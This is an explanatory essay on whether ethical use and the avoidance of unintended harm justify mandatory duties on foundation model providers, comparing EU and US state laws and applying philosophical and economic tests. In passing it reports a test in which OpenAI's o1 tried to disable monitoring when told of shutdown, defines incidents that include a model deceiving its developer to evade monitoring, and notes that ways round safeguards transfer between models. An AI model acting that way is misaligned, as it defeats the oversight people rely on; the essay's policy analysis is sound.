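# Can ethical use and the avoidance of unintended harm justify mandatory obligations on foundation model providers?

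## What is a foundation model provider, and what can the law require of it?

A foundation model is a large AI model, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, that a company trains on broad data and that others can adapt to many tasks. Training one is expensive, so a few companies supply the models that most other AI products use. Legal duties on those companies took effect in the European Union in August 2025, and three US states have since enacted their own. The debate over whether such duties are justified usually concerns two aims, ethical use and the avoidance of unintended harm. Ethical use requires respecting other people's rights and interests, such as privacy, fairness and honesty, as well as not injuring them. Unintended harm is harm that neither the company nor the user meant to cause, whether or not anyone could have foreseen it. A duty is mandatory if the law imposes it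 and penalizes violations, unlike a voluntary commitment, which a company chooses to make.

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a foundation model as one that is trained on broad data, designed for general output, and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. New York and Illinois use the same three tests. The EU's term is "general-purpose AI model", which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* defines as a model that can competently do many distinct tasks and that others can build into a variety of products. A program that only reads chest X-rays meets neither definition, however large it is.

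Some duties apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of compute, which lawmakers use as a rough measure of how capable a model is. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is a single calculation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers with a decimal point. FLOP per second is a measure of a chip's speed, and policy writers sometimes confuse the two.

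### From the model to the product

The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* describes general-purpose AI models as the foundation for many different AI systems. Providers usually make a model available for building these systems in one of two ways. They may keep it on their own servers and sell access, so that a customer's software sends in text and gets text back. Or they may publish the model's weights, the numbers adjusted during training, so that anyone with the hardware can run and change the model. Either way, the expensive training happens once and each further product costs little to add, so thousands of products can be built on a single model.

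In the hypothetical case of a program that drafts discharge letters for hospitals, the provider is the company that trained the underlying model and sells access to it. The downstream developer is a software firm of a dozen people that buys this access, writes standing instructions for the model, connects it to patient records, perhaps trains it a little further on sample letters, and sells the result under its own brand. The deployer is the hospital that buys and uses the program. A doctor checks and signs the draft, and the patient who receives the letter may never learn that the provider exists.

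The AI Act's definition of a provider, quoted in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 101*, covers anyone who develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under their own name, whether for payment or free of charge. The Act also calls the software firm a provider, but of an AI system rather than a model, so "downstream developer" is a clearer name for it. US state laws use the term "developer" instead of "provider", and apply it to anyone who trains a model or starts to. The EU definition excludes models that a company uses only for research and development before they reach the market, but a company in California that keeps a powerful model for its own staff can still have duties. These include providing a summary every three months of any assessment it has made of the catastrophic risks of that internal use.

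One company can hold several of these roles at once. A company that builds a chatbot on its own model is both the model provider and the product maker. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), the Commission's AI Office supervises both the models and such products.

### The duties, from lightest to heaviest

Publishing information is the lightest duty, since it mostly means writing down what the company already knows. The European Commission's *Article 53* requires a provider to keep a technical file for regulators, give documentation to downstream developers, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of what it trained the model on. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, the technical file includes the model's intended tasks, acceptable-use policies, architecture and number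 of parameters. The documentation for downstream developers is the part that would matter to the firm with the discharge letters, because it must give them a good understanding of what the model can and cannot do. California requires a transparency report with each new frontier model (the state laws' term for models above their compute threshold), giving its languages, intended uses and restrictions. The largest developers must add summaries of their risk assessments. Usually, a documentation team updates the files when the model changes, and a lawyer marks what to redact. The state laws allow redactions for trade secrets and security, but the company must describe and justify them and keep the full version for five years. The company also may not make a materially false statement about catastrophic risk.

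The law can also require a company to follow its own safety framework, a written account of how it assesses and reduces the severe risks of its models. Under California's SB 53, a large developer must write a framework, publish it and comply with it. The company decides most of the content, but it must address ten topics, including the thresholds at which a capability becomes dangerous, the protection of unreleased weights, and the use of outside assessors. A company that breaks its own framework can face a financial penalty, so before releasing a model, its engineers have to check that they ran the tests the company promised in its framework. The weakness of this duty is that a company can limit it by promising little. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires the framework to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each topic, while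 SB 53 requires only a description of how it "approaches" them. It is unclear whether a court would give much weight to the difference.

Companies must report incidents by a deadline, so someone on call has to recognise the event, find a lawyer, and decide whether the time has started to run. In Illinois it starts when the developer learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. The state laws define a "critical safety incident" narrowly. The term includes theft of or tampering with a model's weights that results in death or injury, loss of control of a model with the same result, and harm from a catastrophic risk (more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or more than $1 billion of damage, in one incident). It also includes a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic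 risk. A single patient who takes the wrong dose because the model invented a line in a discharge letter would almost certainly fall outside this definition. California and Illinois also protect staff who report dangers, and require an anonymous internal reporting channel with monthly updates to the person who used it.

A duty to test a model and reduce its risks affects how the model is built. Article 55 of the AI Act imposes this duty on providers of models with systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale risk specific to the most capable models. They must evaluate the model using standardised methods that reflect the state of the art, including adversarial testing, in which people deliberately try to make the model misbehave. They must also mitigate the risks they find and secure both the model and the hardware it runs on. For staff, this means weeks of trying to get, for example, weapons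 advice out of a model, and a bad result can mean the model needs more training. The state laws cover testing only through the framework, so the company largely sets its own standard, whereas the EU imposes an external one, although a provider may show compliance by following a Code of Practice. Most of the relevant providers have signed the Code, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*.

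The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires an outside audit every year. According to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), Illinois is the first state to do so. The developer pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and payment may not depend on the findings. The auditor sees unredacted documents, if necessary in a room at the company from which no notes may be taken. The auditor then reports on whether the developer has substantially complied, where and why it deviated, and how good its internal controls are. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days. The audit covers only compliance with the Act's framework and disclosure rules, so a developer that followed its procedures could pass even if its model were dangerous.

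Legislators in New York and California considered mandatory third-party review but dropped it. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), a comparison of nine frameworks by a Washington think tank, reports that New York's did so after fierce opposition, and that California's added the requirement to SB 53 in July 2025 and later removed it. California has since begun regulating the auditors themselves. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) describes two laws of September 2026 that set criteria for designating independent verification organisations and create a register of AI auditors. From 2029, only registered auditors may carry out the audits these laws cover.

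Approval before release is the heaviest obligation. The provider would have to submit its trained model to an official and wait for a decision, possibly while a rival moved ahead. None of the four laws requires this, but the idea is not fringe. CSIS notes that OpenAI advocated licensing for powerful models in 2023, and that the White House briefly explored government review before release after Anthropic restricted access to its Mythos model in April 2026. The order that followed in June created only a voluntary scheme. China comes closer to requiring approval. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* mentions security assessments there for models that could mobilise public opinion.

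Two existing powers resemble approval but fall short of it. New York and Illinois bar large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless they have filed a disclosure statement, but the statement lists names, addresses, owners and contacts, and no official evaluates the model. The EU's power applies after release. In serious cases, the AI Office may request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) explains.

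### What the four laws require

Some of these duties are not yet in force. The EU's have applied since 2 August 2025 to models that reached the market on or after that date, and Wilson Sonsini gives 2 August 2027 as the general deadline for older ones. The Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the National Law Review's *California Enacts SB 53* (2025). New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on condition of an amendment, which became law in March 2026. Botero and Zweifel-Keegan write in *The new frontier* (2026) that the amendment brought the state "neatly into alignment with California". The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that registration is already open. In Illinois, the filing duty begins in 2027 and the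 framework and audit duties in 2028, while the provisions on transparency reports and incidents have no separate start date.

| | EU AI Act, Articles 53 and 55 | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish or hand over information | Training summary, copyright policy, technical file, documentation for downstream developers | Transparency report with each new model | As California, plus a filing every two years | As California, plus a yearly filing |
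| Follow own safety framework | Only through the optional Code of Practice | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Report incidents | Without undue delay | 15 days; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger |
| Test and reduce risk | Yes, to the state of the art | As the framework provides | As the framework provides | As the framework provides |
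| Outside audit | No | No | No | Yearly |
| Approval before release | No | No | No | No |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation |
| Start | 2 August 2025; fines possible since 2 August 2026 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Filing 1 January 2027; framework and audit 1 January 2028 |

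The penalties differ by more than the table suggests. The European Commission's *Article 101* caps fines at 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the ceiling rises with turnover above €500 million. A provider with €10 billion in turnover could be fined up to €300 million. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must hear the provider and find that it acted intentionally or negligently. In California the same company would risk at most $1 million for each violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it. New York and Illinois also charge $1,000 for each day that a required filing is missing.

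The state laws require transparency reports and incident reports from every frontier developer, but the main penalty clauses in all three acts name only large ones. A smaller frontier developer that fails to report an incident breaks the law but faces no fine under those clauses. If a mandatory obligation is a duty backed by a penalty, the smaller developer's duty to report incidents barely qualifies.

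The laws also differ in which of the two aims they serve. The state frameworks, risk summaries and incident reports deal with catastrophic risk and barely address ethical use. The EU's duties cover copyright, and its idea of systemic risk includes harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights. Suppose the discharge-letter program wrote worse letters for patients from one ethnic group. If the model caused the problem and the problem was widespread enough, the provider might have to treat it as a systemic risk in the EU. In California, New York and Illinois, it would fall outside the catastrophic-risk duties, and the patients would have to rely on other laws.

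## When may a government compel a company for the sake of ethics or to prevent accidents?

A government needs a reason to compel companies, as the four laws do, even when the rule itself is sensible. The usual case for binding providers runs like this:

1. Foundation models can cause serious harm that nobody intends.
2. Their providers can reduce that harm.
3. Providers will not reduce it enough unless the law binds them.
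4. The burden of binding them is proportionate to the harm this prevents.
5. So the government may impose binding duties on them.

Documented incidents can show that models cause serious harm. For harm that has not happened yet, the evidence has to come from tests, simulations and comparisons with other technologies. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), which California's governor commissioned, defends this kind of evidence on the grounds that nobody has to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do extensive damage. The report also recommends looking at marginal risk, the danger a model adds to what people already accept from older tools such as search engines.

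Showing that providers can reduce the harm takes engineering evidence, such as a model's error rate before and after a fix. This evidence is hard to get. Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, cite research in which minor changes to the format of a harmful request made leading language models switch between refusing and complying 5 to 20 percent of the time. A model that passes a safety test could therefore fail it when the same requests are formatted differently.

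The claim that providers will not do enough voluntarily is probably the hardest to establish, because it concerns what companies would have done under a different law. The best evidence is indirect and comes from how they behaved before the duties applied, how they behave where no duties apply, and what they could gain by taking less care.

Proportionality depends partly on cost estimates and partly on a judgement about how much risk is acceptable, which no measurement can settle. Aviation regulators have made that judgement by allowing a safety-critical function such as flight control to fail at most once in a billion hours of operation. Levy and Perl find no comparable figure in any major AI framework. They propose that a public authority first set an acceptable failure rate and that engineers then test whether a system meets it, so that nobody makes the value judgement by accident during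 a technical assessment.

Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion follows only if preventing this sort of harm is a proper reason for compulsion, and people who agree on every fact can disagree about that. The argument from ethical use needs a similar premise, which is harder to defend because "ethical" covers both other people's rights and their opinions.

### Unintended harm

The best-known version of the missing premise is the harm principle in John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859). It holds that society may use force against one of its members only to prevent harm to others, and that the person's own good is not a sufficient reason. Laws that make drivers wear seat belts are hard to justify under this principle, since the driver bears most of the risk. Duties on foundation model providers are easier to justify, since most of the people at risk are outside the company. For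 example, a patient whose discharge letter contains an invented dose did not choose the model and may not know that one was used. Bommasani and colleagues argue more broadly that individuals cannot meaningfully opt out of AI's effects on society once the technology is widespread.

Mill also thought that trade was a social act. Anyone who sells goods to the public affects other people's interests, so society may in principle regulate the sale. He usually thought it wiser, though, to leave trade free. A company that sells access to a model therefore has a weaker claim to be left alone than a person choosing how to live.

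The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* lists the conditions usually attached to the harm principle: the victims have not voluntarily accepted the harm, the harm is severe enough, it is probable, and the measure is proportional to it. Harm from an invented dose could meet all of these conditions, but a catastrophe that has never happened may not count as probable.

The principle covers unintended harm, as does ordinary law. A person is negligent if they owe others a duty of care, fail to take the care a reasonable person would take, and so cause a kind of injury they could have foreseen. The provider seems negligent if its own tests showed that its model sometimes invents doses and it sold the model for medical drafting without a warning. If no reasonable test would have revealed the fault, the provider does not seem negligent, and the patient may have to bear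 the loss. Gardiner (2004), a philosopher writing about climate change, notes that American law sometimes imposes strict liability, under which a party pays for the harm it caused even if it was not negligent.

Unintended harm includes harm that nobody could have foreseen, so negligence covers only part of it. But a company can foresee more if it looks harder. A duty to test a model, or to track what goes wrong after release, makes some of this harm foreseeable. This is a good reason to impose such duties, even on a provider that has been careful by the standards of the day.

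Negligence law also requires a victim, whereas a company can break SB 53 or the AI Act without hurting anyone. Punishing such a company needs a justification, as does punishing a drunk driver who gets home safely. Most people would say the driver had no right to endanger others. The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson has tried to work out when people may expose others to risk. Standard risk analysis adds up everyone's expected costs and benefits. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hansson objects that this sum leaves out who gets the benefits, who bears the costs, and whether people took the risk willingly or had it imposed on them.

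In *The Ethics of Risk* (2013), Hansson starts from a presumption that nobody may impose a risk on anyone else. Taken strictly, that would forbid driving, so he allows people to be exposed to a risk if the exposure is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to their advantage. Drivers endanger each other, but nearly everyone benefits from having roads, and the same traffic rules apply to everyone.

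Under Hansson's test, it would not be enough for a provider to show that its model does more good than harm overall. The patient should also benefit, perhaps through a clearer letter or an earlier discharge, and the provider should have kept the risk down. Binding rules are an obvious way to build a fair system, because they hold every provider to the same precautions. The test is weakest on what counts as fair, because it does not specify how large the patient's benefit must be or who decides.

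If someone deliberately makes a poison with a model's help, the harm does not count as unintended here, because the user aimed at it. The state laws' duties on catastrophic risk are partly about such misuse, so an argument from accidents alone cannot support all of them. The harm principle still applies to misuse, and a supplier can be negligent in making another person's crime easy.

### Ethical use

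Some duties of ethical use are closely related to the duty not to cause harm. Mill's idea of harm included injury to certain interests that ought to be treated as rights. A model that reveals private medical records injures such an interest even if nobody is physically hurt, and so does a model that writes worse letters for patients from one ethnic group. A government that accepts the harm principle can therefore require providers to prevent such injuries without adopting a new theory of the law's purpose.

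Other duties would enforce values on which decent people differ. They would dictate, for example, how a model should discuss abortion, whether it may write erotic fiction for adults, or how respectful it should be towards religion or the state. The classic dispute about such laws began in 1957, when a British government committee recommended decriminalising homosexual acts between consenting adults in private. The English judge Patrick Devlin objected that a shared morality holds a society together, so society may defend it by law, much as it defends itself against treason, a position known as legal moralism. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart replied that Devlin had no evidence that societies collapse when private morals change, and that he had confused a change in a society's morality with the destruction of the society. Hart did not think most people's disapproval of something was enough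 to justify punishing it.

Devlin's argument is hard to apply to foundation models because a provider sells the same model in dozens of countries, and it is unclear whose shared morality the law would protect. But the argument has more force here than it did in 1957, because a handful of companies decide how their models answer moral questions from enormous numbers of people. That is a more plausible threat to a society's common values than anything two adults do in private. Hart's demand for evidence still applies, though, and a law could address much of the concern by requiring providers to disclose the values they train into a model, while leaving the choice of values to them.

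Governments already differ on this. According to Levy and Perl, China's 2023 rules on generative AI require services that can influence public opinion to adhere to "core socialist values", which is legal moralism or close to it. In the United States, the constitution's protection of free speech limits such requirements. Bommasani and colleagues note that American courts are more likely to uphold a disclosure duty if the information is "purely factual and uncontroversial" than if it is "highly subjective". A law might therefore require a provider to report what its model did, but a law prescribing the views the model expresses would be vulnerable in court.

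Rights cannot always be separated clearly from contested values. Nearly everyone favours fairness, for example, but an engineer often has to choose between making a model equally accurate for every group and making it give every group the same share of favourable answers. In *Principles Alone Cannot Guarantee Ethical AI* (2019), Brent Mittelstadt argued that the many published lists of AI principles conceal such disagreements. He compared AI development with medicine, where ethical principles do guide practice. Doctors share the aim of protecting the patient's health, and they have a long professional history, tested methods for turning principles into decisions, and licensing bodies and courts that hold them to account. He found that AI developers lacked all of these.

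People often cite Mittelstadt in favour of binding law, and his point about accountability supports it. But a statute that only told providers to be fair would be as vague as a company's list of principles, even if it imposed fines. His argument favours specific duties, such as testing a model for differences between named groups and publishing the result. The legislature would then have to say which differences matter and defend that choice in public.

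The two grounds therefore support different duties:

| Duty | To prevent unintended harm | For ethical use |
|---|---|---|
| Give documentation to downstream developers | Yes; they need it to avoid mistakes | Yes, where it covers bias and privacy |
| Summarise training data and respect copyright | Hardly at all | Yes; it protects creators' rights |
| Report incidents | Yes | Only if violations of rights count as incidents |
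| Test the model and reduce its risks | Yes | Yes, for discrimination and privacy |
| Train the model to express approved values | No | Only if Devlin was right |

### Acting before the evidence is complete

Bias, unreliable answers and privacy violations have happened often enough for the harm principle to apply in the ordinary way. Bommasani and colleagues, drawing on an international scientific report, class these as risks with established evidence. They put loss of control, in which a model acts harmfully without human direction, among the risks for which evidence is growing but still unclear. In 2025, some experts thought society-wide harm was decades away, while others thought it could come within months. The international report calls this an "evidence dilemma" because a government may waste its effort if it acts early and may be too late if it waits.

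The precautionary principle is the usual response, but its versions differ greatly in strength. Under the Rio Declaration, which a United Nations conference agreed in 1992, governments may not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. The Wingspread statement, which about 35 scientists, lawyers, officials and environmentalists wrote in 1998, goes further and puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the risky activity. Under the Rio version, a foundation model provider could not defeat a proposed duty merely by replying that the danger is unproven. The Wingspread version would make the provider prove that the model is safe, which is close to requiring approval before release.

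Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, rejects the strong version of the precautionary principle because precautions carry risks of their own. Long trials for new medicines protect patients from bad drugs but also delay good ones. A country that bans nuclear power may burn more coal. If every option endangers someone's health, a rule against endangering health forbids every option, including doing nothing. A slow approval process for foundation models might also create risks, for example by leaving hospitals with an older model that makes more mistakes.

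Defenders of precaution can reasonably reply, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, that most versions of the principle apply only to severe harms and that the dangers of acting and of not acting are seldom equal. The philosopher Daniel Steel reviewed the historical record and found many delayed responses to real hazards. In the supposed cases of excessive precaution, governments had often not regulated at all, or had taken mild, reversible steps such as putting a warning label on products containing saccharin. He thinks delay is the more common mistake because influential companies profit now, while the harm is uncertain or far away. AI seems to fit that description, though a pattern among chemicals and foods may not carry over to software.

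Sunstein accepts the weak version. He calls it a truism, but a useful one against companies that demand certainty before being regulated. He thinks the response should match the evidence. Weak evidence might justify more research, stronger evidence might justify making companies disclose the risk, and still stronger evidence might justify controls. On that scale, the duties to publish and to report need less evidence than a duty to reduce risk, and requiring approval before release needs the most.

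Gardiner tries to find a middle way, using a rule from decision theory called maximin. It tells people to compare the worst outcome of each option and choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Followed everywhere, the rule is far too timid. Suppose option A pays 7 or 6, depending on events, and option B pays 15 or 5. Maximin selects A, giving up a chance of 15 to avoid ending up one point lower. Sunstein (2020), in *Maximin*, calls it a "terrible idea" for regulation in general, though attractive under some conditions. Gardiner would confine it to cases that meet three conditions, which he takes from the political philosopher John Rawls:

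- The people deciding have no reliable probabilities.
- They care little about what they might gain by taking the risk.
- Taking the risk could lead to an unacceptable outcome.

A later version of Gardiner's principle adds that the bad outcome must be realistic. Hopster, another philosopher, observes that everyone who works on the subject seems to agree on this point. Gardiner argues that climate change meets the three original conditions because some possible outcomes are catastrophic, nobody knows the probability of abrupt change, and stabilising emissions would cost an estimated 2 percent of world production, which he suggests people would not much mind giving up.

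Everyday errors by foundation models do not meet these conditions. A hospital can count how often a program invents a dose and compare this with how often tired doctors do it, so ordinary cost-benefit analysis is enough. Loss of control is a better candidate. In *‘We simply do not know’* (2024), Sunstein mentions AI catastrophe as a danger that some people think is possible but cannot be given a probability. Mass deaths would be an unacceptable outcome by any standard.

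It is disputable how realistic the danger is, but there is some evidence for it. Bommasani and colleagues cite a test in which OpenAI's o1 model was given information suggesting that it would be shut down and that its actions were monitored. It tried to disable the monitoring 5 percent of the time. They did not think such results showed an immediate risk, but companies have since released much more capable models.

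The condition about gains is the hardest to meet. People care a great deal about what AI might do for medicine or science, so Gardiner's principle does not support a ban. But a reporting duty would still allow AI development, and society would give up only some staff time and perhaps a few days before a release. Hardly anyone would mind losing that to avoid a catastrophe.

There is a catch, however. Maximin works when the cautious option guarantees a tolerable result, and a duty to test or report guarantees nothing of the kind. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a catastrophe costs 100 and a duty costs 1. The duty might prevent the catastrophe, might turn out to be unnecessary, or might fail:

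| | The duty would prevent a catastrophe | No catastrophe in any case | Catastrophe in any case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impose the duty | −1 | −1 | −101 |
| Do not impose it | −100 | 0 | −100 |

The worst result with the duty is −101 and the worst without it is −100, so maximin rules out the duty, which is absurd. A related rule, minimax regret, does better. Regret is how much worse a choice turns out than the best choice would have been, and the rule selects the choice with the smallest maximum regret. That is the duty, because a government that imposes it can regret at most 1, the wasted cost, while one that does not can regret 99. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits Anthony Chisholm and Harry Clarke with showing that minimax regret can favour precautions even when nobody is sure they will work, provided the possible damage is large enough.

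The rule is too permissive. With the same three columns, it favours any duty that costs less than half as much as the catastrophe, even if that duty is very expensive. It would justify a heavy duty where a light one would work equally well, unless the table included the light one.

So none of these duties fully meets Gardiner's conditions. A ban might guarantee safety but would sacrifice gains that people care about, while lighter duties would sacrifice little but not guarantee safety. *There is no core to precaution*, a reply to Gardiner, disputes that any single decision rule can capture precaution, and the example above gives some reason to agree. These problems do not undermine Sunstein's weak version, which permits a government to act on incomplete evidence but leaves open how much the government may demand.

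### The proportionality test, applied to incident reporting

Bommasani and colleagues call regulation proportionate if a company's obligations match the risk, so that the company has the resources to comply and the burden does not curb innovation. They link this to the Bletchley Declaration of 2023, in which the United States and 29 other governments agreed to consider a proportionate approach to AI. This is sound advice for legislators, but it does not include checking whether a less burdensome measure would work.

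Courts in the European Union, Canada and many other places apply a proportionality test when a public authority restricts someone's rights or freedoms. The test usually has four stages, and a measure must pass all of them. American courts do not generally use it, so a challenge to SB 53 would proceed differently, but the stages are a good way to examine a duty anywhere. Incident reporting can serve as an example because it appears in all four laws.

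The government must have a **legitimate aim**, meaning a purpose it is entitled to pursue. Learning about dangerous failures to prevent more of them clearly qualifies, but harassing a company because its owner has annoyed the government does not. If a law made providers report every time a model criticised the state, whether its aim was legitimate would depend on whether one sides with Hart or Devlin.

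The measure must be suitable, meaning that it helps to achieve the aim, even if only partly. Reporting can help because models from different companies often share weaknesses. Bommasani and colleagues note that a trick for getting round one language model's safeguards frequently works on others, so one provider's report can protect another provider's customers.

Howell (2024) argues in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in a World of Uncertainty* that rules based on managing risk cannot prevent harm that nobody could have foreseen, and that rules for particular uses would be better. A reporting duty also partly answers this objection, because regulators can define an incident by its result, such as death or financial loss, and learn the cause afterwards. The state laws lose some of this advantage because their short lists of critical safety incidents would miss many unexpected incidents.

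Poor compliance is the main reason to doubt the suitability of a duty to report incidents. Bommasani and colleagues cite evidence that people often fail to report adverse reactions to medicines and vaccines even where the law requires it. A provider that reports an incident risks bad publicity and perhaps a lawsuit, while a smaller developer that fails to report one faces little risk under the state laws. The duty probably still helps, but less than one would expect from reading the statutes.

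A mandatory obligation must be necessary, meaning that no less burdensome measure would work as well. One alternative to mandatory incident reporting is to monitor the news. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, collects press reports of AI incidents without requiring anything from providers. But this misses incidents that journalists haven't heard about, including any that are visible only in a provider's own records. Another alternative is voluntary reporting with some protection for those who come forward. In American aviation, for example, NASA collects confidential safety reports on behalf of the aviation regulator. This system relies on people wanting to report. Bommasani and colleagues suggest combining mandatory reports from developers with voluntary ones from users.

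The necessity test also applies to details such as reporting deadlines. New York and Illinois set a much shorter deadline than California's 15 days. The shorter deadline should fail the test if regulators do nothing with a report in its first two weeks, because it then adds a burden without improving safety, but it could well pass if they use the time to warn other providers about a shared weakness. The result depends less on the wording of the statute than on whether the state has hired staff to read the reports.

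**Balance.** Finally, the benefit must be worth the burden, even if no lighter measure is available. Incident reporting does fairly well, because most of the burden on a provider arises only when something has gone wrong. The burden on the government can be larger. Bommasani and colleagues cite an estimate that handling mandatory reports of cyberattacks would cost the American cybersecurity agency billions of dollars over ten years, though they expect the benefits to far exceed the cost. Those reports come from companies across the country's critical infrastructure, whereas there are only a few frontier developers. Reports can also expose trade secrets or security flaws, which is a reason to let regulators keep some of them confidential.

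The case for mandatory incident reporting weakens if "incident" is defined more broadly. A duty to report every false statement by a model would produce millions of reports, making the dangerous incidents hard to find. Bommasani and colleagues therefore recommend starting with a small, tightly defined set of harms and widening it as regulators learn from the reports.

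## Why bind the provider and not only those who use the model?

A duty can be proportionate and still fall on the wrong company. When a clinic's chatbot gives a patient dangerous advice, the law could place responsibility on the clinic, the software firm that built the chatbot, the provider that trained the model, or all three. Clinics and makers of medical software already have legal duties. Supporters of binding the provider as well need to show that it can prevent harm the others cannot, or prevent the same harm at lower cost.

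### What only the provider can do

A software firm that buys access to a model usually cannot see the training data or change the weights. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025) point out in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* that this may make it hard for the firm to identify and reduce risks. For example, models sometimes reproduce personal data from their training sets. Teichmann (2026) observes in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* that the provider can detect and reduce this far better than its customers can, by adjusting the training or adding filters. A customer could also add a filter, but would not know which names and addresses to look for.

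Bias raises a similar problem. *Protect the EU AI Act* (2023), by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, argues that biased training data makes a model's output more discriminatory whatever product developers do. This is a little too strong, since a firm that sells a program for ranking job applicants can test the rankings and correct some of them. But the underlying model would still be biased, and every other customer of the same provider would have to make its own corrections.

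One provider can have a great many customers. Williams and colleagues report that the number of organisations using Microsoft's service for building on OpenAI's models grew from over 1,000 in early 2023 to over 18,000 late that year. Bonat, Cavicchini and Valer write in *Foundation Models* that almost all the most advanced models are adaptations of a few foundation models, so they may all inherit the same biases. Under the AI Act's definition, quoted by artificialintelligenceact.eu, a systemic risk must be able to spread "at scale across the value chain", meaning from the provider through to the deployers.

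Shared flaws also make a second opinion less useful. Suppose two programs each miss a dangerous drug interaction 5 percent of the time. If their errors are independent, a hospital that runs both would miss it 0.25 percent of the time. If the programs share a model and its blind spot, the hospital could still miss it 5 percent of the time while believing it had checked twice.

### The cheapest cost avoider

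In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the American legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that accident law should minimise the sum of the harm accidents do and the money people spend on preventing them. The law should therefore usually put the cost of an accident on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply, the "cheapest cost avoider", who need not be the person most to blame. Calabresi was writing about who should pay after an accident, but the same reasoning helps to decide who should have to take a precaution.

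Suppose a parent asks a clinic's chatbot how much paracetamol syrup to give a small child. The syrup comes in two strengths, and the model gives the dose for the weaker one without asking which the parent has. Suppose, again with invented figures, that this flaw does $5,000 of harm a year at the average clinic. A nurse could catch every such error by reading the answers before parents see them, which would cost each clinic $20,000 a year. The provider could remove the flaw for $1 million a year.

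| Yearly cost | 20 clinics use the model | 2,000 clinics use the model |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the flaw alone | $100,000 | $10 million |
| Each clinic pays a nurse to check | $400,000 | $40 million |
| The provider removes the flaw | $1 million | $1 million |

If children's injuries are given a monetary value, doing nothing is the cheapest option with 20 clinics. Above 200 clinics, the provider's fix costs less than the harm. Using nurses to prevent the error costs more than the harm at any number of clinics. A law that required 2,000 clinics to prevent the error would make them spend $40 million to avoid $10 million of harm. If the law required only compensation, the clinics would save money by paying it and letting the injuries continue.

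If bargaining took no time or money, the clinics could jointly pay the provider to fix the model. In practice, most would buy the chatbot from a software firm and never deal with the provider. Each clinic would also prefer the others to pay, and the parents would not be part of the negotiation.

This argument covers only flaws that many products share. Other precautions depend on local knowledge, and the provider would be an expensive choice for those:

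| Precaution | Who can take it most cheaply | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Test the model on dosing questions and retrain it if it gets them wrong | Provider | It can change the model, and one fix reaches every product |
| Warn customers about the mistakes the model still makes | Provider | It already has the test results |
| Make the chatbot take doses from an approved drug reference | Software firm | It knows that the product is for clinics |
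| Test the finished chatbot | Software firm | The provider never sees the finished product |
| Send urgent questions to a nurse | Clinic | It knows its patients and who is on duty |
| Report wrong answers | Clinic | It hears about them first |
| Check the strength on the bottle | Parent, once the chatbot asks | Nobody else can see the bottle |

Teichmann reaches a similar division of labour from four principles. Three of them, control, foreseeability and capability, mostly concern who can prevent the harm at a reasonable cost. A hospital, for instance, can foresee that its doctors will rely too much on a diagnostic tool, and can train them not to. The fourth, benefit, is that those who profit from AI should bear some responsibility for its effects. Calabresi's test does not consider who benefits, but this principle could settle cases in which two companies could take a precaution at the same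 cost.

A provider might try to avoid the problem by training its model to refuse medical questions. That would be easy for the provider, but people would lose useful answers, and Calabresi's method has to count that loss as well. Or the provider might forbid medical use in its terms and do nothing more, but the ban would prevent few overdoses unless the provider enforced it. The member states' 2022 version of the AI Act would have let providers escape responsibility in roughly this way. The Mozilla Foundation's *The AI Act and Foundation Models* (2023) objects to that "boilerplate legal disclaimer".

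### The case for regulating use instead

Arthur Mensch, co-founder of the French provider Mistral AI, described a model "almost as a programming language" at a conference in October 2023 (Sifted, *It is up to developers — not builders — to make AI safe*, 2023). On this view, whoever builds an application is responsible for its safety. A month later, Mensch argued that the law bans malware but does not regulate C, the programming language people write it in, and that nobody can regulate "an engine devoid of usage" (quoted in Willison, 2023).

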